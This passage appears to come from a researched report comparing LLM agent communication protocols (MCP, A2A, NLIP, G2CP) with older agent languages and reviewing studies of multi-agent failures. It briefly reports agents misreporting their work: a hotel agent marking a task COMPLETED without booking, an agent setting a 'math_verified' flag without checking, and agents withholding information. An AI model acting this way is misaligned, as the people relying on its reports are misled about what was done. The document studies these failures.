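Many smaller protocols remain. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine that developers were actively maintaining, two of which let agents negotiate their message format while running. They expect some convergence in the short term, but doubt that any one protocol can be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once.

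### One tool call in MCP

In MCP, a server offers tools and a client, the program that runs the model, calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tools, uses a weather service as an example. In simplified form, the server publishes this:

```
name:         get_weather_data
description:  "Get current weather data for a location"
input:        location      string   "City name or zip code"
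output:       temperature   number   "Temperature in celsius"
              conditions    string   "Weather conditions description"
              humidity      number   "Humidity percentage"
```

The field names and types form a schema, a machine-checkable description of what a message may contain. The phrases in quotation marks are ordinary prose. In the 1990s only programmers could use such prose, but now the model reads it too.

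Suppose a traveller asks his assistant whether he will need a coat in New York. The client has already fetched the list of tools and shown it to the model. The model chooses the weather tool from the descriptions and writes `New York` as the location. The client sends the call, and the server must validate the input, so it rejects a call that has no location or has a number in place of text. It returns a temperature of 22.5, a humidity of 65 and the words "Partly cloudy". The server must make this result fit the output schema, and the client should check that it does. The model then reads the result and tells the traveller he won't need a coat.

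Software has verified that the location is a string and the temperature is a number, but what they mean is left to interpretation. The string `10115` is a postcode in central Berlin and also a zip code in Manhattan, so a traveller bound for Berlin could get the weather for New York. A server whose developer overlooked the word "celsius" could return Fahrenheit, and the validator would accept the number because it doesn't check values against descriptions. The model might notice that 72.5 degrees Celsius is too hot for anywhere on Earth. It would be less likely to notice the error if the number were 35, which is a hot day in Celsius and just above freezing in Fahrenheit.

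The same specification has a simpler weather tool with no output schema, which returns a line of text giving the temperature as 72°F. An assistant connected to both tools would get Celsius from one and Fahrenheit from the other. A capable model can handle this because each tool gives its unit somewhere in words. A KQML program that received a share price of 14 could not work out the unit this way. This is a real improvement, but it depends on someone having written the unit down.

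MCP also sends some errors to the model. If the client asks for an unknown tool, that is a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. But if a flight tool gets a date in the past, it can reply, in the specification's example, that the departure date must be in the future and that today is 08/08/2025. The model can then correct the date and try again. This helps only when the server notices a problem. If the server mixes up the day and the month, as in the earlier hotel booking, both dates may lie in the future and no error results. (The date in the specification's example happens to be the same in either order.)

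The effects of a call are also described mostly in prose. In one example from the specification, a shopping server creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must include in later calls. If baskets expire after 24 hours, the specification advises the developer to say so in the tool's description, where the model can see it. Developers can also add notes on how a tool behaves, but clients must not trust these notes unless they trust the server. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

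### Making a model's output fit the schema

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can ask the model for data that fits the schema and rely on it to correct its mistakes using error messages. A stricter method is constrained decoding, also known as structured outputs, which MCP leaves to the client's developer.

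In constrained decoding, software turns the schema into rules about what may come next. Before the model commits to a token, the software rules out every token that could not lead to a valid message. It then scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one:

```
new probability = old probability / total for all allowed tokens   (allowed)
                = 0                                                (not allowed)
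```

After `{"location":`, for instance, the model can produce only a space or an opening quotation mark. The finished message always fits the schema, but a length limit can still cut the output off before it is complete.

The trouble comes when the schema has no place for what the user wants. Suppose that a hotel's booking tool has a field for meals that accepts only `none` or `breakfast`, and the traveller wants half board, which includes dinner. If each value is a single token, the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

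| Value | Model's own probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `half-board` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `breakfast` | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| `none` | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0 |

The client will probably send `breakfast`. The message is valid, so the hotel cannot tell that the model gave a much higher probability to a value missing from the schema. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written `half-board`, the server would have rejected it, and the assistant could have told the traveller. A developer can reduce the risk of such hidden errors by adding a value such as `other` or a comments field, but only after realising that guests may want something else.

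A schema also cannot stop a model from putting a value of the right type in the wrong field. If a flight tool takes an origin and a destination, both strings, a call that swaps them is still valid.

### One task in A2A

A tool usually does one defined thing, while an agent can take on a job, ask questions about it and work for hours. In Ghumare's example, a planner agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has never interacted with, using the request "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" (SFO is San Francisco's airport).

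The planner's software first fetches the vendor's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the vendor's website. The card lists the ways to connect in order of preference, with the protocol version for each, and the software uses the first one it supports. If the two sides have no version in common, the planner gets an error identifying the mismatch. The card also declares optional functions, such as sending notifications when a task changes. If it does not declare notifications, the vendor's software must return an error when asked for them.

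The card's list of skills is harder to check. Each skill has a description, tags and examples, which another agent reads when deciding whether to send work. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the data types, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare compares the examples to product copy. The planner's model therefore chooses an agent based on that agent's claims about itself. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which can prove who issued a card but not that its claims are true.

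Next, the planner sends its message, which has one or more parts. Each part can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Software can check that the vendor accepts that kind of content, but the vendor's model has to work out what the text asks for. For example, the main highway from Mountain View to the airport has toll lanes beside free ones, so "avoid tolls" could rule out the whole highway or only the toll lanes.

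The vendor can answer a simple request with a single message. Otherwise it opens a task, which has its own identifier, and reports the task's state as it goes. Since version 1.0, the software raises an error if the vendor reports progress before opening the task or sends an ordinary message after opening it. If the vendor's agent needs the departure time, it can set the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask, but the protocol leaves it to the vendor's model to determine that the time is needed.

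Finally, the vendor attaches the route to the task as an artifact, A2A's term for a result, and sets the task's state to `COMPLETED`. The planner's software can confirm that the result belongs to this task and that the vendor has declared the work finished. The planner still has to examine the route to find out whether it avoids tolls.

### Are task states acts or commitments?

An A2A message has no field for its communicative act. Its role field shows only whether the client or the agent wrote it. If a traveller's assistant sends a hotel's agent the text "double room, 4 May, two nights", the agent may take it as an order or an enquiry. Either way, the task can pass through the same states and end in `COMPLETED`, with a booking if the agent took it as an order and a price if it took it as an enquiry. The assistant can avoid the ambiguity by writing "please book", which an LLM can tell apart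 from "do you have", but the protocol leaves the wording to the sender.

The vendor's side has more structure. A2A has nine task states, one of which is only a technical placeholder. Most of the others resemble steps in FIPA's protocol for requests:

| A2A task state | Nearest FIPA act |
|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | None |
| `WORKING` | `agree` |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED`, `AUTH_REQUIRED` | A question or request back to the client |
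| `REJECTED` | `refuse` |
| `FAILED` | `failure` |
| `COMPLETED` | `inform`, with the result |
| `CANCELED` | `inform` that the work has stopped |

When an agent reports a new state, it performs a limited kind of communicative act by telling the client the status of the work. A2A sets no condition on what the agent believes, so it avoids the conformance problem that Wooldridge identified in FIPA's definitions. However, `COMPLETED` proves only that the agent reported completion.

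Task states are not commitments in Singh's sense. An agent can move a task from `WORKING` to `FAILED` without breaking any rule of the protocol, and neither state creates a deadline or an obligation. In the earlier pump sale, the seller's agent might set the task to `COMPLETED` when the courier collects the pump. The buyer is still waiting for the pump, but the buyer's agent has to open a new task to object, because a finished task rejects further messages. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as "a stable contract for assigning work and following the result", using "contract" in the programmer's sense of a specified interface.

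A2A's task states could still support commitments that someone else defines. A marketplace could rule that `COMPLETED` in a sale means the goods have reached the buyer, and use the record of states and messages as evidence. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding one piece of this with the Agent Payments Protocol, for authorising payments between shopping and merchant agents that communicate over A2A.

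A2A also improves on FIPA's `cancel`, because a client can use a task's identifier to cancel the whole task, not just a single act. The server tries to stop the work but does not guarantee success. The two companies have to decide who pays for work already done.

### NLIP and the case against fixed structure

NLIP's designers chose to standardise much less. According to Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), a message needs only a format, a subformat and content:

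```
{ "format":    "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content":   "I am running on port 8000 locally" }
```

Every conforming program must support English text. A sender may include a message type, but the standard reserves only the value `control`, for messages about policies and settings. The meaning of any other value "is left to the end-point receiving the message". Even this small standard is ambiguous about how to mark a control message. One clause gives `control` as a value of the message type. Another specifies how programs respond when a "control field" is set to true, but the clause on message formats includes no such field.

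Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) argues that a fixed structure forces both sides to use the same rigid interface, causes trouble when one side upgrades, and limits what developers can add. With NLIP, one program can store a host and a port in two fields, while another stores the single string `localhost:8000`. Each uses an LLM to turn the same sentence about port 8000 into its own format, and the two LLMs can be different.

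The designers give an example of this going wrong. A registry records whether each agent on its list is idempotent, meaning that repeating an operation has no further effect. Agent B sends the message "I am idempotent B running on URI V". The registry's LLM misinterprets it and records that B is not idempotent. The registry then sends B a request to confirm that it does not support idempotency. B replies that it does support it, and the registry corrects its record.

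The correction works because the registry restates what it has recorded, whereas FIPA's `agree` only repeated the sender's own terms. But the NLIP standard does not require a receiver to restate anything. A registry that replied "Thank you, you are registered" would also conform, and its error would remain.

### What the test suites test

MCP and A2A both have public conformance tests, which FIPA's semantics never had. The *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) tests clients and servers against the specification. The MCP project uses the results to grade its developer kits. The Ruby kit, for example, passed every test when it reached version 1.0.

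The tests can lag behind the protocol. Plain, a web framework with its own MCP server, had to use a prerelease of the tests to check that server against the July 2026 version of MCP, because the latest regular release covered only the November 2025 version.

According to the A2A project's description of its compatibility kit for version 0.3, the kit separates mandatory requirements from optional ones and uses the agent card to decide which tests apply. An agent that advertises a function therefore has to show that the function works. A second test kit, A2A's *ITK* (2026), checks whether developer kits in different programming languages and versions can work together, which KQML's implementations never had to prove.

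These suites resemble Laukkanen's list of 28 requirements for a FIPA platform, but their checks are automatic and they have far more users. They can detect a missing field, a wrong error code or an update out of order. A weather server that returns Fahrenheit in the Celsius field can still pass, and so can a hotel agent that reports `COMPLETED` without booking a room. A tester could catch the first error by comparing the server's reading with a thermometer, and the second by phoning the hotel. But a general suite cannot include such tests, because each requires knowing what a particular tool or agent is supposed to do.

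### Is this FIPA's gap again?

The four levels of agreement make it easier to compare the old languages with the new protocols:

| | KQML | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Fixed message fields, with content in any notation | Fixed message fields, with content in any notation | Fixed message format and a schema for each tool's input | Fixed data model, with free text or data inside messages |
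| Communicative act | About two dozen reserved performatives, first defined in English | 22 acts defined in a logic of belief and intention | Operations such as calling a tool; the description gives the tool's purpose | No act on the client's messages; task states on the agent's side |
| Reference of terms | The name of an ontology | The name of an ontology, which the sender may omit | Field names, types and prose descriptions | Whatever the text, data and agent card convey |
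| Consequences | Undefined | Permitted replies, but no debts or duties | Prose in the tool's description, if the developer includes it | Which steps may follow in a task, but no debts or duties |

The new protocols are strongest at the level of syntax, where they also have the best tests. At the other levels they mostly define less than FIPA did. In A2A this is partly deliberate, since its specification lists as a principle that agents should cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Many of A2A's backers compete with each other and would not want to reveal how their agents work. A standard based on beliefs would also have the old problem that nobody outside an agent could check what it believes. The specification does promise consistent "core semantics", but these cover tasks, messages and cards, not the subject matter of the messages.

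In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues compared 18 protocols, including MCP and A2A. They found good support for delivering messages, defining schemas and tracking tasks, but little for asking what an unclear request means, establishing a shared context, or checking that the receiver understood a message as the sender meant it. They call this a semantic gap and argue that developers fill it with prompts and custom code, which creates hidden work in maintaining and connecting systems.

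The criticism seems fair for most of the protocols, though `INPUT_REQUIRED` in A2A gives an agent a standard way to ask for clarification. MCP has a similar result that lets a server request a missing detail or a confirmation before it finishes a call. Both protocols define how to ask and leave the model or the developer to decide when to do so.

Still, this omission is much less damaging than it would have been in 1999. FIPA tried to define meaning, though most developers ignored its definitions. The new protocols define less and rely on an LLM, which FIPA's agents did not have, to interpret the text. An LLM can use the word "celsius" in a description or recognize that "please book" is an instruction without anyone writing an ontology first.

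It also makes the meaning of a message depend on things the other side cannot see. Suppose one company's prompt tells its agent to treat any request with dates as a firm booking, while another's tells its agent to quote a price first. Both agents can pass every conformance test, and neither prompt appears on an agent card. A prompt can give each agent its own idiolect, in Singh's sense, and the prompt's owner can rewrite it at any time without changing any field in the protocol.

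## How often do LLM agents misread each other, and do fixed formats help?

Nobody has measured how often LLM agents misread each other's messages. That would require a record of what each sender meant and what each receiver understood. Researchers have instead collected tasks that groups of agents failed and sorted the failures by type.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source systems, which failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Six experts read about 150 traces (complete records of a run), averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong without starting from a list of expected faults. The team derived 14 types of failure from these notes. Three annotators then labelled small samples independently and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement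 expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces. On a sample that experts had also labelled, o1 found 77 per cent of the failures the experts had found, and 83 per cent of its labels were correct. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open-weight coding models. The study lists one model for each set of runs, so sender and receiver apparently always used the same model.

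### Which failures were misreadings?

Six of the 14 types come under "inter-agent misalignment", and together they make up about 32 per cent of the failures. None of them is defined as misreading a message:

| Type of failure | Share of all labelled failures | Could it be a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.2% | No, the fault lies within one agent |
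| The agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Sometimes, if a misunderstood message caused the drift |
| The agent does not ask about something unclear | 6.8% | Often, though it may only lack data |
| The agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Sometimes, if it did not see why the input mattered |
| The conversation restarts without reason | 2.2% | No |
| The agent withholds information | 0.85% | No, the other agent never received it |

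The shares for all 14 types add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of the failures found, not of tasks or messages. The two types closest to misreading, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring input, make up 8.7 per cent. This is a rough guide to how much misreading occurred and could be too high or too low. In the study's example of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format a username had to take. The supervisor did not ask, and its logins kept failing. Neither agent misread anything, but the supervisor's silence looks much like a failure to ask for clarification.

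Cemri and colleagues have no separate failure type for an agent that misreads a message but is confident it understood. The hotel's agent that mistook an order for an enquiry would not have asked for clarification, because the message would have seemed clear to it. An annotator might have labelled this error as disobeying the task specification. That type makes up 11.8 per cent of failures, but Cemri and colleagues count it as a problem of system design.

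Some papers give a higher figure for misalignment. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, cites Cemri and colleagues for a figure of 36.94 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier version of their study, based on just over 200 traces, and the figure from the larger collection has replaced it. Neither the old figure nor the new one measures how often agents miscommunicate, because the most common failure in the misalignment category is an agent acting against its own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a breakdown for its own agents, but its figures match those of Cemri and colleagues almost digit for digit, so they should not count as a second measurement.

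These systems are also an easier case than the one ACLs were meant for, because the agents in each system were designed together and ran on the same model. Agents from different companies that can't see each other's prompts may well misread each other more often.

### Misreadings that other agents correct

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and explanations, and can then revise their own. Most debates lasted five rounds or fewer. The agents ran on open-weight models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Small GPT models did most of the labelling. On 200 debates that people also labelled, the automatic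 labels had an F-measure of 0.84.

In 62.1 per cent of the failed debates, the agents kept to a wrong view of the problem even after a correction, and in 59.6 per cent they agreed too early. Misread questions and mismatched interpretations were among the errors agents most often corrected before the final round. Of a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2 per cent also contained at least one error, but agents persisted with a wrong view in only 8 per cent of the successful debates, compared with 60 per cent of comparable failed ones. In a debate, a misreading seems to do most harm when the group adopts it. This is less reassuring for a booking, where only one agent reads the message and no other agent can object.

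Pitre and colleagues report fewer communication failures in teams of agents that share a single model than in mixed teams. However, they explain in an appendix that the two kinds of team answered different questions. The difference may therefore have nothing to do with the models, and it does not show that agents understand each other better when they share one.

Automatic labels also have limits. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that 75.17 per cent of failures in its tests produced no error message, so someone had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. When several LLMs judged the same failures, they disagreed about the detailed causes. Those judges saw only the final response and the correct answer, whereas o1 had read whole traces for Cemri and colleagues. Even so, a share as small as 1.9 per cent could depend heavily on which model did the labelling.

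### Free text against a fixed format

Classifying failures does not show whether another message format would have stopped them. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better protocols would be enough to prevent them, because they saw these failures even among agents that shared a framework and wrote in ordinary language. They think agents are poor at working out what other agents need to know, but they did not test this by changing the format.

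Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared formats in *MASBench*, using three tasks in which each agent sees only part of the information. In the first task, two agents each hold half of the evidence needed to answer a question. They either write freely or put each statement inside a tag: `Q` for a question, `R` for a response or `A` for a final answer. The tags work like a very small set of KQML performatives.

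In the second task, five agents with private calendars look for a 20-minute slot when all of them are free. They negotiate in prose in one version and send JSON messages in the other. The JSON version has three phases, in which the agents report which parts of each day are broadly free, propose exact slots, and vote 1 or 0 on a numbered list. In both versions, the agents have a record of the slots already proposed and rejected.

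The third task is a game. Four to eight agents move around a grid, collect wood, sand and stone, and deliver them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can send one message per round to one teammate. In the structured version, a message has three lines, as in this invented example:

```
STATE: id=Agent_2; loc=(6,7); carry=sand:4; goal=deposit; action=LEFT
OBS:   warehouse at (3,8) has room for 4 sand
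MSG:   I will fill this one, so take your sand elsewhere.
```

Software writes the state line from the game's records and selects the observation from evidence the sender has. The LLM writes only the last line. The software also rejects coordinates, quantities and capacities that the evidence does not support. This nearly enforces FIPA's rule that a sender must believe what it says, which is possible because the software has a record of everything the agent has seen.

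All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The table gives each model's score with free text, then with the fixed format:

| Model | Shared evidence | Scheduling | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 → 33.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 → 49.7 | 2 → 42 | 59.0 → 60.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 50.9 → 55.5 | 36.5 → 62.5 | 28.6 → 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 38 → 63 | 59.0 → 60.1 |
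| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 → 59.2 | 40 → 63.5 | 59.8 → 62.1 |

The evidence score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The scheduling score is the percentage of meetings for which the team found a slot that suited everyone. The game score compares what the team delivered with the result of a planning program that had access to the whole map.

The fixed format did better in every row, but the format was rarely the only thing that changed. In the evidence task, the prompt for the tagged version also requires the first message to ask a question and forbids it from giving a final answer. In one free-text run, an agent called Alice had to say which of two writers had won more prizes. She assumed that nobody had won the prizes missing from her half of the evidence, and answered wrongly before her partner Bob had written anything. In the tagged run she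 asked Bob first, and the team got it right. An instruction to ask before answering might have worked just as well with free-text messages.

Scheduling improved the most, probably largely because of the phases and the voting. One scheduling case does involve something like a misreading. Four agents had voted yes to a slot at 08:00 on day 4, and the fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20". A person would probably take that as agreement, but the agent keeping the tally continued to list the slot as awaiting votes, and the team ran out of rounds without arranging a meeting. It was clear which slot the message referred to, but not whether it was a vote. When votes had to be 1 or 0, the same team settled on that slot in the third round.

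The game is the fairest test of the format itself, and the average gains from the format were smallest there, ranging from 1.1 to 2.3 points. These are averages over five runs per map, with no error bars, so some of the difference could be chance. Letting agents choose whether and to whom to write, instead of picking a teammate at random, raised free-text scores by 2.4 to 6.6 points. For all four models, agents scored lower with structured messages to random teammates than with free text to teammates they chose.

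The check on unsupported claims can also miss a claim that was well founded when one agent sent it but out of date when another used it. In one failed run, teammates told an agent carrying sand that a warehouse had room. When the agent stood on the warehouse, its own current view showed no room for sand. It blamed the conflict on a delay in its display, trusted the teammates' report and tried to unload, which failed. The agent had understood the message correctly but gave it too much weight. The records do not show how the wrong report arose.

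### Clearer references or less to read?

A fixed format could help because the receiver can tell exactly what a message refers to, because it has less irrelevant text to read, or both. In the game, both changed at once, since the coordinates came from records and the volume of messages fell by between a fifth and nearly a half. Separating the two effects would require another group of agents whose messages were ordinary prose cut to the same length, and MASBench does not include one.

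In the scheduling results, teams using the fixed format arranged many more meetings, but they also exchanged more text in total: 67 per cent more with GPT-5-nano and 58 per cent more with DeepSeek-V3.2. Less reading is therefore unlikely to explain their improvement. Either the voting procedure or clearer references could still explain it.

*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept ordinary prose but changed what reached each agent. Its software finds messages that largely repeat each other, and a small language model merges them. In a test with 20 agents, this gave them about 7 per cent less text to read than a standard system did. Accuracy rose by 6.77 per cent on algebra problems with Gemma-2-27B, but by only 0.82 per cent on a broad exam with DeepSeek-V3.2. So teams can improve without a typed format. But the method also shows agents original messages from further up the chain, which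 they would otherwise get only through another agent's summary. This extra information may have mattered more than the shorter text.

None of these experiments counted ambiguous references before and after the change. They give fairly good evidence that organised, concise exchanges help teams finish tasks, but much weaker evidence that a fixed format reduces misreadings. Most of the models in MASBench were also small or inexpensive. A stronger model might misread free text less often and so gain less from a format, or it might use the format better.

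### What a format can cost

When a format is fixed, agents can fail by not following it. *MASLab* (2025) examines a system called AgentVerse, in which an LLM first recruits a set number of agents and must list them in a prescribed form. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, format errors caused 57 per cent of the failures on a mathematics test, 53 per cent on a broad exam, and about a fifth on a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the usual share is probably lower. Chu and colleagues found 11 format violations among 40 low-scoring runs of their evidence task.

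Constrained decoding would prevent most such errors, but it can interfere with the model's reasoning. LLMs often do better on a hard problem when they work through it in writing before answering. If the schema has room only for the answer, or puts the answer before the explanation, the model has to answer before it has worked through the problem.

Developers can avoid this by letting the model reason before it answers. Many recent models already do so in separate text before they begin the message, so the schema restricts only what they send. For other models, a developer can put a reasoning field before the answer field. In MASBench, for example, an agent that has to discard free periods too short for the meeting must first fill in a log with entries such as "09:00-09:10 (10m) -> REJECT", then list the periods that remain.

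The voting message in the same benchmark has no such log. Before the votes, it has a `math_verified` field, which the agent must set to true to confirm that it has compared the times. An agent that guessed would send the same value as one that had calculated, much as a FIPA agent could send an `inform` whether or not it believed the content.

The fixed formats in MASBench raised the average score for every model on every task, so any damage to reasoning was smaller than the benefits. The only score that fell was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's on the easier evidence questions, from 59.5 without tags to 59.0 with them. But the experiment could not measure any such damage separately. Agents wrongly judged whether a slot suited them in 15 of the 40 failed scheduling runs examined, and that sample mixed free-text runs with structured ones. Testing whether the format contributed to these errors would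 require running the same votes with and without a field where agents write out their reasoning.

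## How do typed graph messages work, and which misreadings do they prevent?

The formats that Chu and colleagues tested labelled the parts of a message, but much of the content was still prose that the receiver had to interpret. A typed graph message replaces more of that prose with references to nodes and relations of declared types in a shared graph, so the receiver can look up what the sender means.

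One detailed design is G2CP, the Graph-Grounded Communication Protocol, which two researchers at the University of Lorraine developed for agents that help maintain factory equipment. Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, illustrate the problem with three agents. The first diagnoses a "bearing failure" and asks the second for the repair procedure. The second takes this to mean bearing trouble in general and retrieves the procedure for a different type of bearing. The third then estimates the cost from the wrong parts list. In G2CP, the first agent would send this instead:

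```
TRAVERSE FROM {Part:B-4521} VIA {addressed_by} FOR 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

The receiver starts at the node for part B-4521, follows every `addressed_by` relation one step, and returns what it finds. Ben Khaled and Monticolo compare this to handing a colleague a database query instead of an email, and claim that it leaves "no room for misinterpretation".

### The graph and its two operations

The nodes of the graph represent things such as components, faults and repair procedures. Each node has an identifier, one type, and attributes such as a serial number or an installation date. It also has an embedding, a list of numbers that software computes from the node's description to compare meanings. Each edge represents a relation from one node to another and has a type, a weight between 0 and 1, and a timestamp.

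A message has five parts:

```
⟨ sender, receiver, act, operation, context ⟩
```

The context contains a label for the conversation and the part of the graph under discussion. The operation replaces the content field of FIPA-ACL, and there are only two kinds:

```
TRAVERSE(S, T, h, ret)   Start at the nodes in S, follow edges whose type
                         is in T for up to h steps, and return the whole
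                         subgraph, the paths or only the end points.
```

UPDATE(D)                Add and remove the nodes and edges listed in D.
```

At each step, a traversal adds the neighbours of the nodes it has already reached. The formula for these neighbours contains a slip, shown here in simplified notation:

```
Printed:    N(S,T) = { v_i : v_i is in S and has an edge to some v_j
                             of a type in T }
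Corrected:  N(S,T) = { v_j : some v_i in S has an edge to v_j
                             of a type in T }
```

The printed formula returns the source nodes, so a traversal would never leave its starting point. Ben Khaled and Monticolo give the correct version in a three-page paper on G2CP for the AAMAS conference in May 2026. With that correction, the nodes reached after h steps are S_h, where:

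```
S_0 = S
S_k = S_(k-1) ∪ N(S_(k-1), T)      for k = 1, ..., h
```

A sender can specify the starting nodes by identifier, by type, or by a condition, such as all symptoms with a severity above 0.8. It can also write `{CURRENT_FOCUS}`, which stands for the current topic of the conversation. This placeholder works much like the word "it" and is safe only if both agents have the same record of the conversation.

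### Seven acts

G2CP keeps the communicative acts of the older languages and attaches a social commitment to each, following Singh:

| Act, from A to B | What A does | Who is then committed, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| `REQUEST` | Asks B to carry out an operation | B, to return the result or an error |
| `INFORM` | Reports the result of an operation A has carried out | A, to the result being part of the shared graph |
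| `QUERY` | Asks whether an operation would find anything | B, to a truthful yes or no |
| `PROPOSE` | Suggests an operation | B, to evaluate it and answer with `CONFIRM` or `REJECT` |
| `CONFIRM` | Endorses a result from B | A, to having verified the result |
| `REJECT` | Objects to B's operation or result, which B must then not act on | A, to the operation having broken a constraint |
| `UPDATE` | Tells B to change the graph | B, to make the change if it is valid |

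These commitments are much easier to check than FIPA's conditions on belief. To check whether an agent kept its `INFORM` commitment, an auditor compares the reported subgraph with the graph. Some preconditions still mention beliefs (for example, A should believe that B can carry out a request), but the checks don't depend on them.

The commitment behind `INFORM` is weak, however. An agent asked about bearing B-4521 could reply with facts about another bearing, and the reply would still be part of the graph. The commitment behind `REQUEST` covers this case, because the requester can run the operation again and compare results. But G2CP also restricts which relations each agent may use. In the paper's example, the diagnostic agent may follow `causes` and `indicates` but not `addressed_by`, so it could not repeat the search for a repair procedure, and an auditor with wider access would have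 to do it.

Some of the acts also overlap. `CONFIRM` means that the sender has verified a result, but agents also use it to accept a `PROPOSE`, when there may be no result to verify. The agent that looks for patterns in old repairs sends its suggestions for new edges as `UPDATE`, which the table of acts defines as a command. This does little harm inside one system, because the agent in charge of the graph validates each change, but developers at two companies could easily implement these acts differently.

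### A pressure drop in a hydraulic circuit

Ben Khaled and Monticolo trace a user's question through their system, about what causes pressure drops in one hydraulic circuit. A dispatcher agent receives it and passes work to specialists. The messages below follow their pattern, in shortened form and with invented node names:

```
1. Dispatcher -> Diagnostic agent
   REQUEST  TRAVERSE FROM {Symptom:pressure_drop_HC3}
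                     VIA {causes, indicates} DEPTH 2 RETURN SUBGRAPH

2. Diagnostic agent -> Dispatcher
   INFORM   seal_wear -[causes]-> pressure_drop_HC3

3. Diagnostic agent -> Procedural agent
   REQUEST  TRAVERSE FROM {Fault:seal_wear}
                     VIA {addressed_by} DEPTH 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH

4. Procedural agent -> Diagnostic agent
   INFORM   seal_wear -[addressed_by]-> replace_seal_kit
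```

The first message is a request for everything within two steps of the symptom along two types of edge. The diagnostic agent finds a fault and includes the fault's identifier in the third message, so the procedural agent doesn't have to work out which fault it means. The dispatcher's language model then turns the collected subgraphs into an answer in ordinary prose. Ben Khaled and Monticolo count 189 tokens for their version of the exchange and estimate that agents writing free text would have needed more than 1,400.

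However, the first message does not work under the definition of traversal, which follows edges forwards, from v_i to v_j. In the example, the `causes` edge runs from the fault to the symptom, as it would in English, but the search starts at the symptom. An agent that applied the definition exactly would look for effects of the pressure drop and miss the worn seal.

To see the effect, suppose that the graph contains these three invented edges:

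```
seal_wear      -[causes]->  pressure_drop
pump_wear      -[causes]->  pressure_drop
pressure_drop  -[causes]->  slow_press
```

A search from `pressure_drop` along `causes`, one step deep, then depends on the convention:

| Edges the agent follows | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Forwards | `slow_press` |
| Backwards | `seal_wear`, `pump_wear` |
| In both directions | All three |

An agent that expects causes gets an effect instead when the result is `slow_press`. The message was valid, the receiver executed it correctly under its own convention, and the result is part of the graph.

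The paper doesn't settle which convention applies. Its database pattern follows edges forwards, in line with the definition, but the proof in its appendix uses all edges "incident to" the starting nodes, which includes both directions. In a second example, a `causes` edge runs from high oil temperature to a lubrication failure, so it points from symptom to fault. Readers have to choose a convention themselves, as would anyone building a compatible agent. A designer who noticed the ambiguity could fix it in one line, for instance by adding a `caused_by` relation.

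The second example has another discrepancy. An operator reports a grinding noise, pressure fluctuations and oil at 85°C. The message allows only `causes` and `indicates` edges, but the returned paths also contain `located_in` and `leads_to`. Without the `leads_to` edge, the high temperature would connect only to the lubrication failure, so only two of the three symptoms would point to a worn bearing.

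### Executing an operation and choosing one

Ben Khaled and Monticolo prove that the same operation on the same graph gives the same result whichever agent carries it out. This determinism theorem holds if every agent follows edges in the same direction and finishes the search. In their implementation, however, a search of more than two steps stops early at 1,000 nodes, and any search can time out after 30 seconds. The result of a large search could therefore depend on the order in which the software visits nodes or on how busy the machine is.

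More importantly, the theorem begins with an operation that someone has already chosen. G2CP chooses one in six steps:

1. A language model picks out the phrases in the question that refer to equipment, symptoms, faults or parts.
2. Software matches each phrase to a node.
3. A model classifies the question as diagnostic, procedural, predictive or factual.
4. A fixed table converts this class into a set of edge types.
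5. A model estimates how many steps the search needs, from one to three.
6. Software assembles the message.

Three of these steps depend on a model's judgement. If an operator asks why a pump keeps failing, the model could treat this as a request for a diagnosis or for a forecast, which lead to different edge types. If it chooses the wrong one, the agents will run the wrong search, even if they make no mistakes in carrying it out.

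The second step is entity linking, which means matching a phrase such as "the main pump" to one identified item in the graph. The software computes an embedding for the phrase and compares it with the embedding of every node, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. It takes the node with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.85. Some invented scores show how this can go wrong:

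| Phrase | Best match | Second best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grinding at 1200 RPM" | `grinding_1200RPM`, 0.97 | `grinding_low_speed`, 0.81 | Links to the right symptom |
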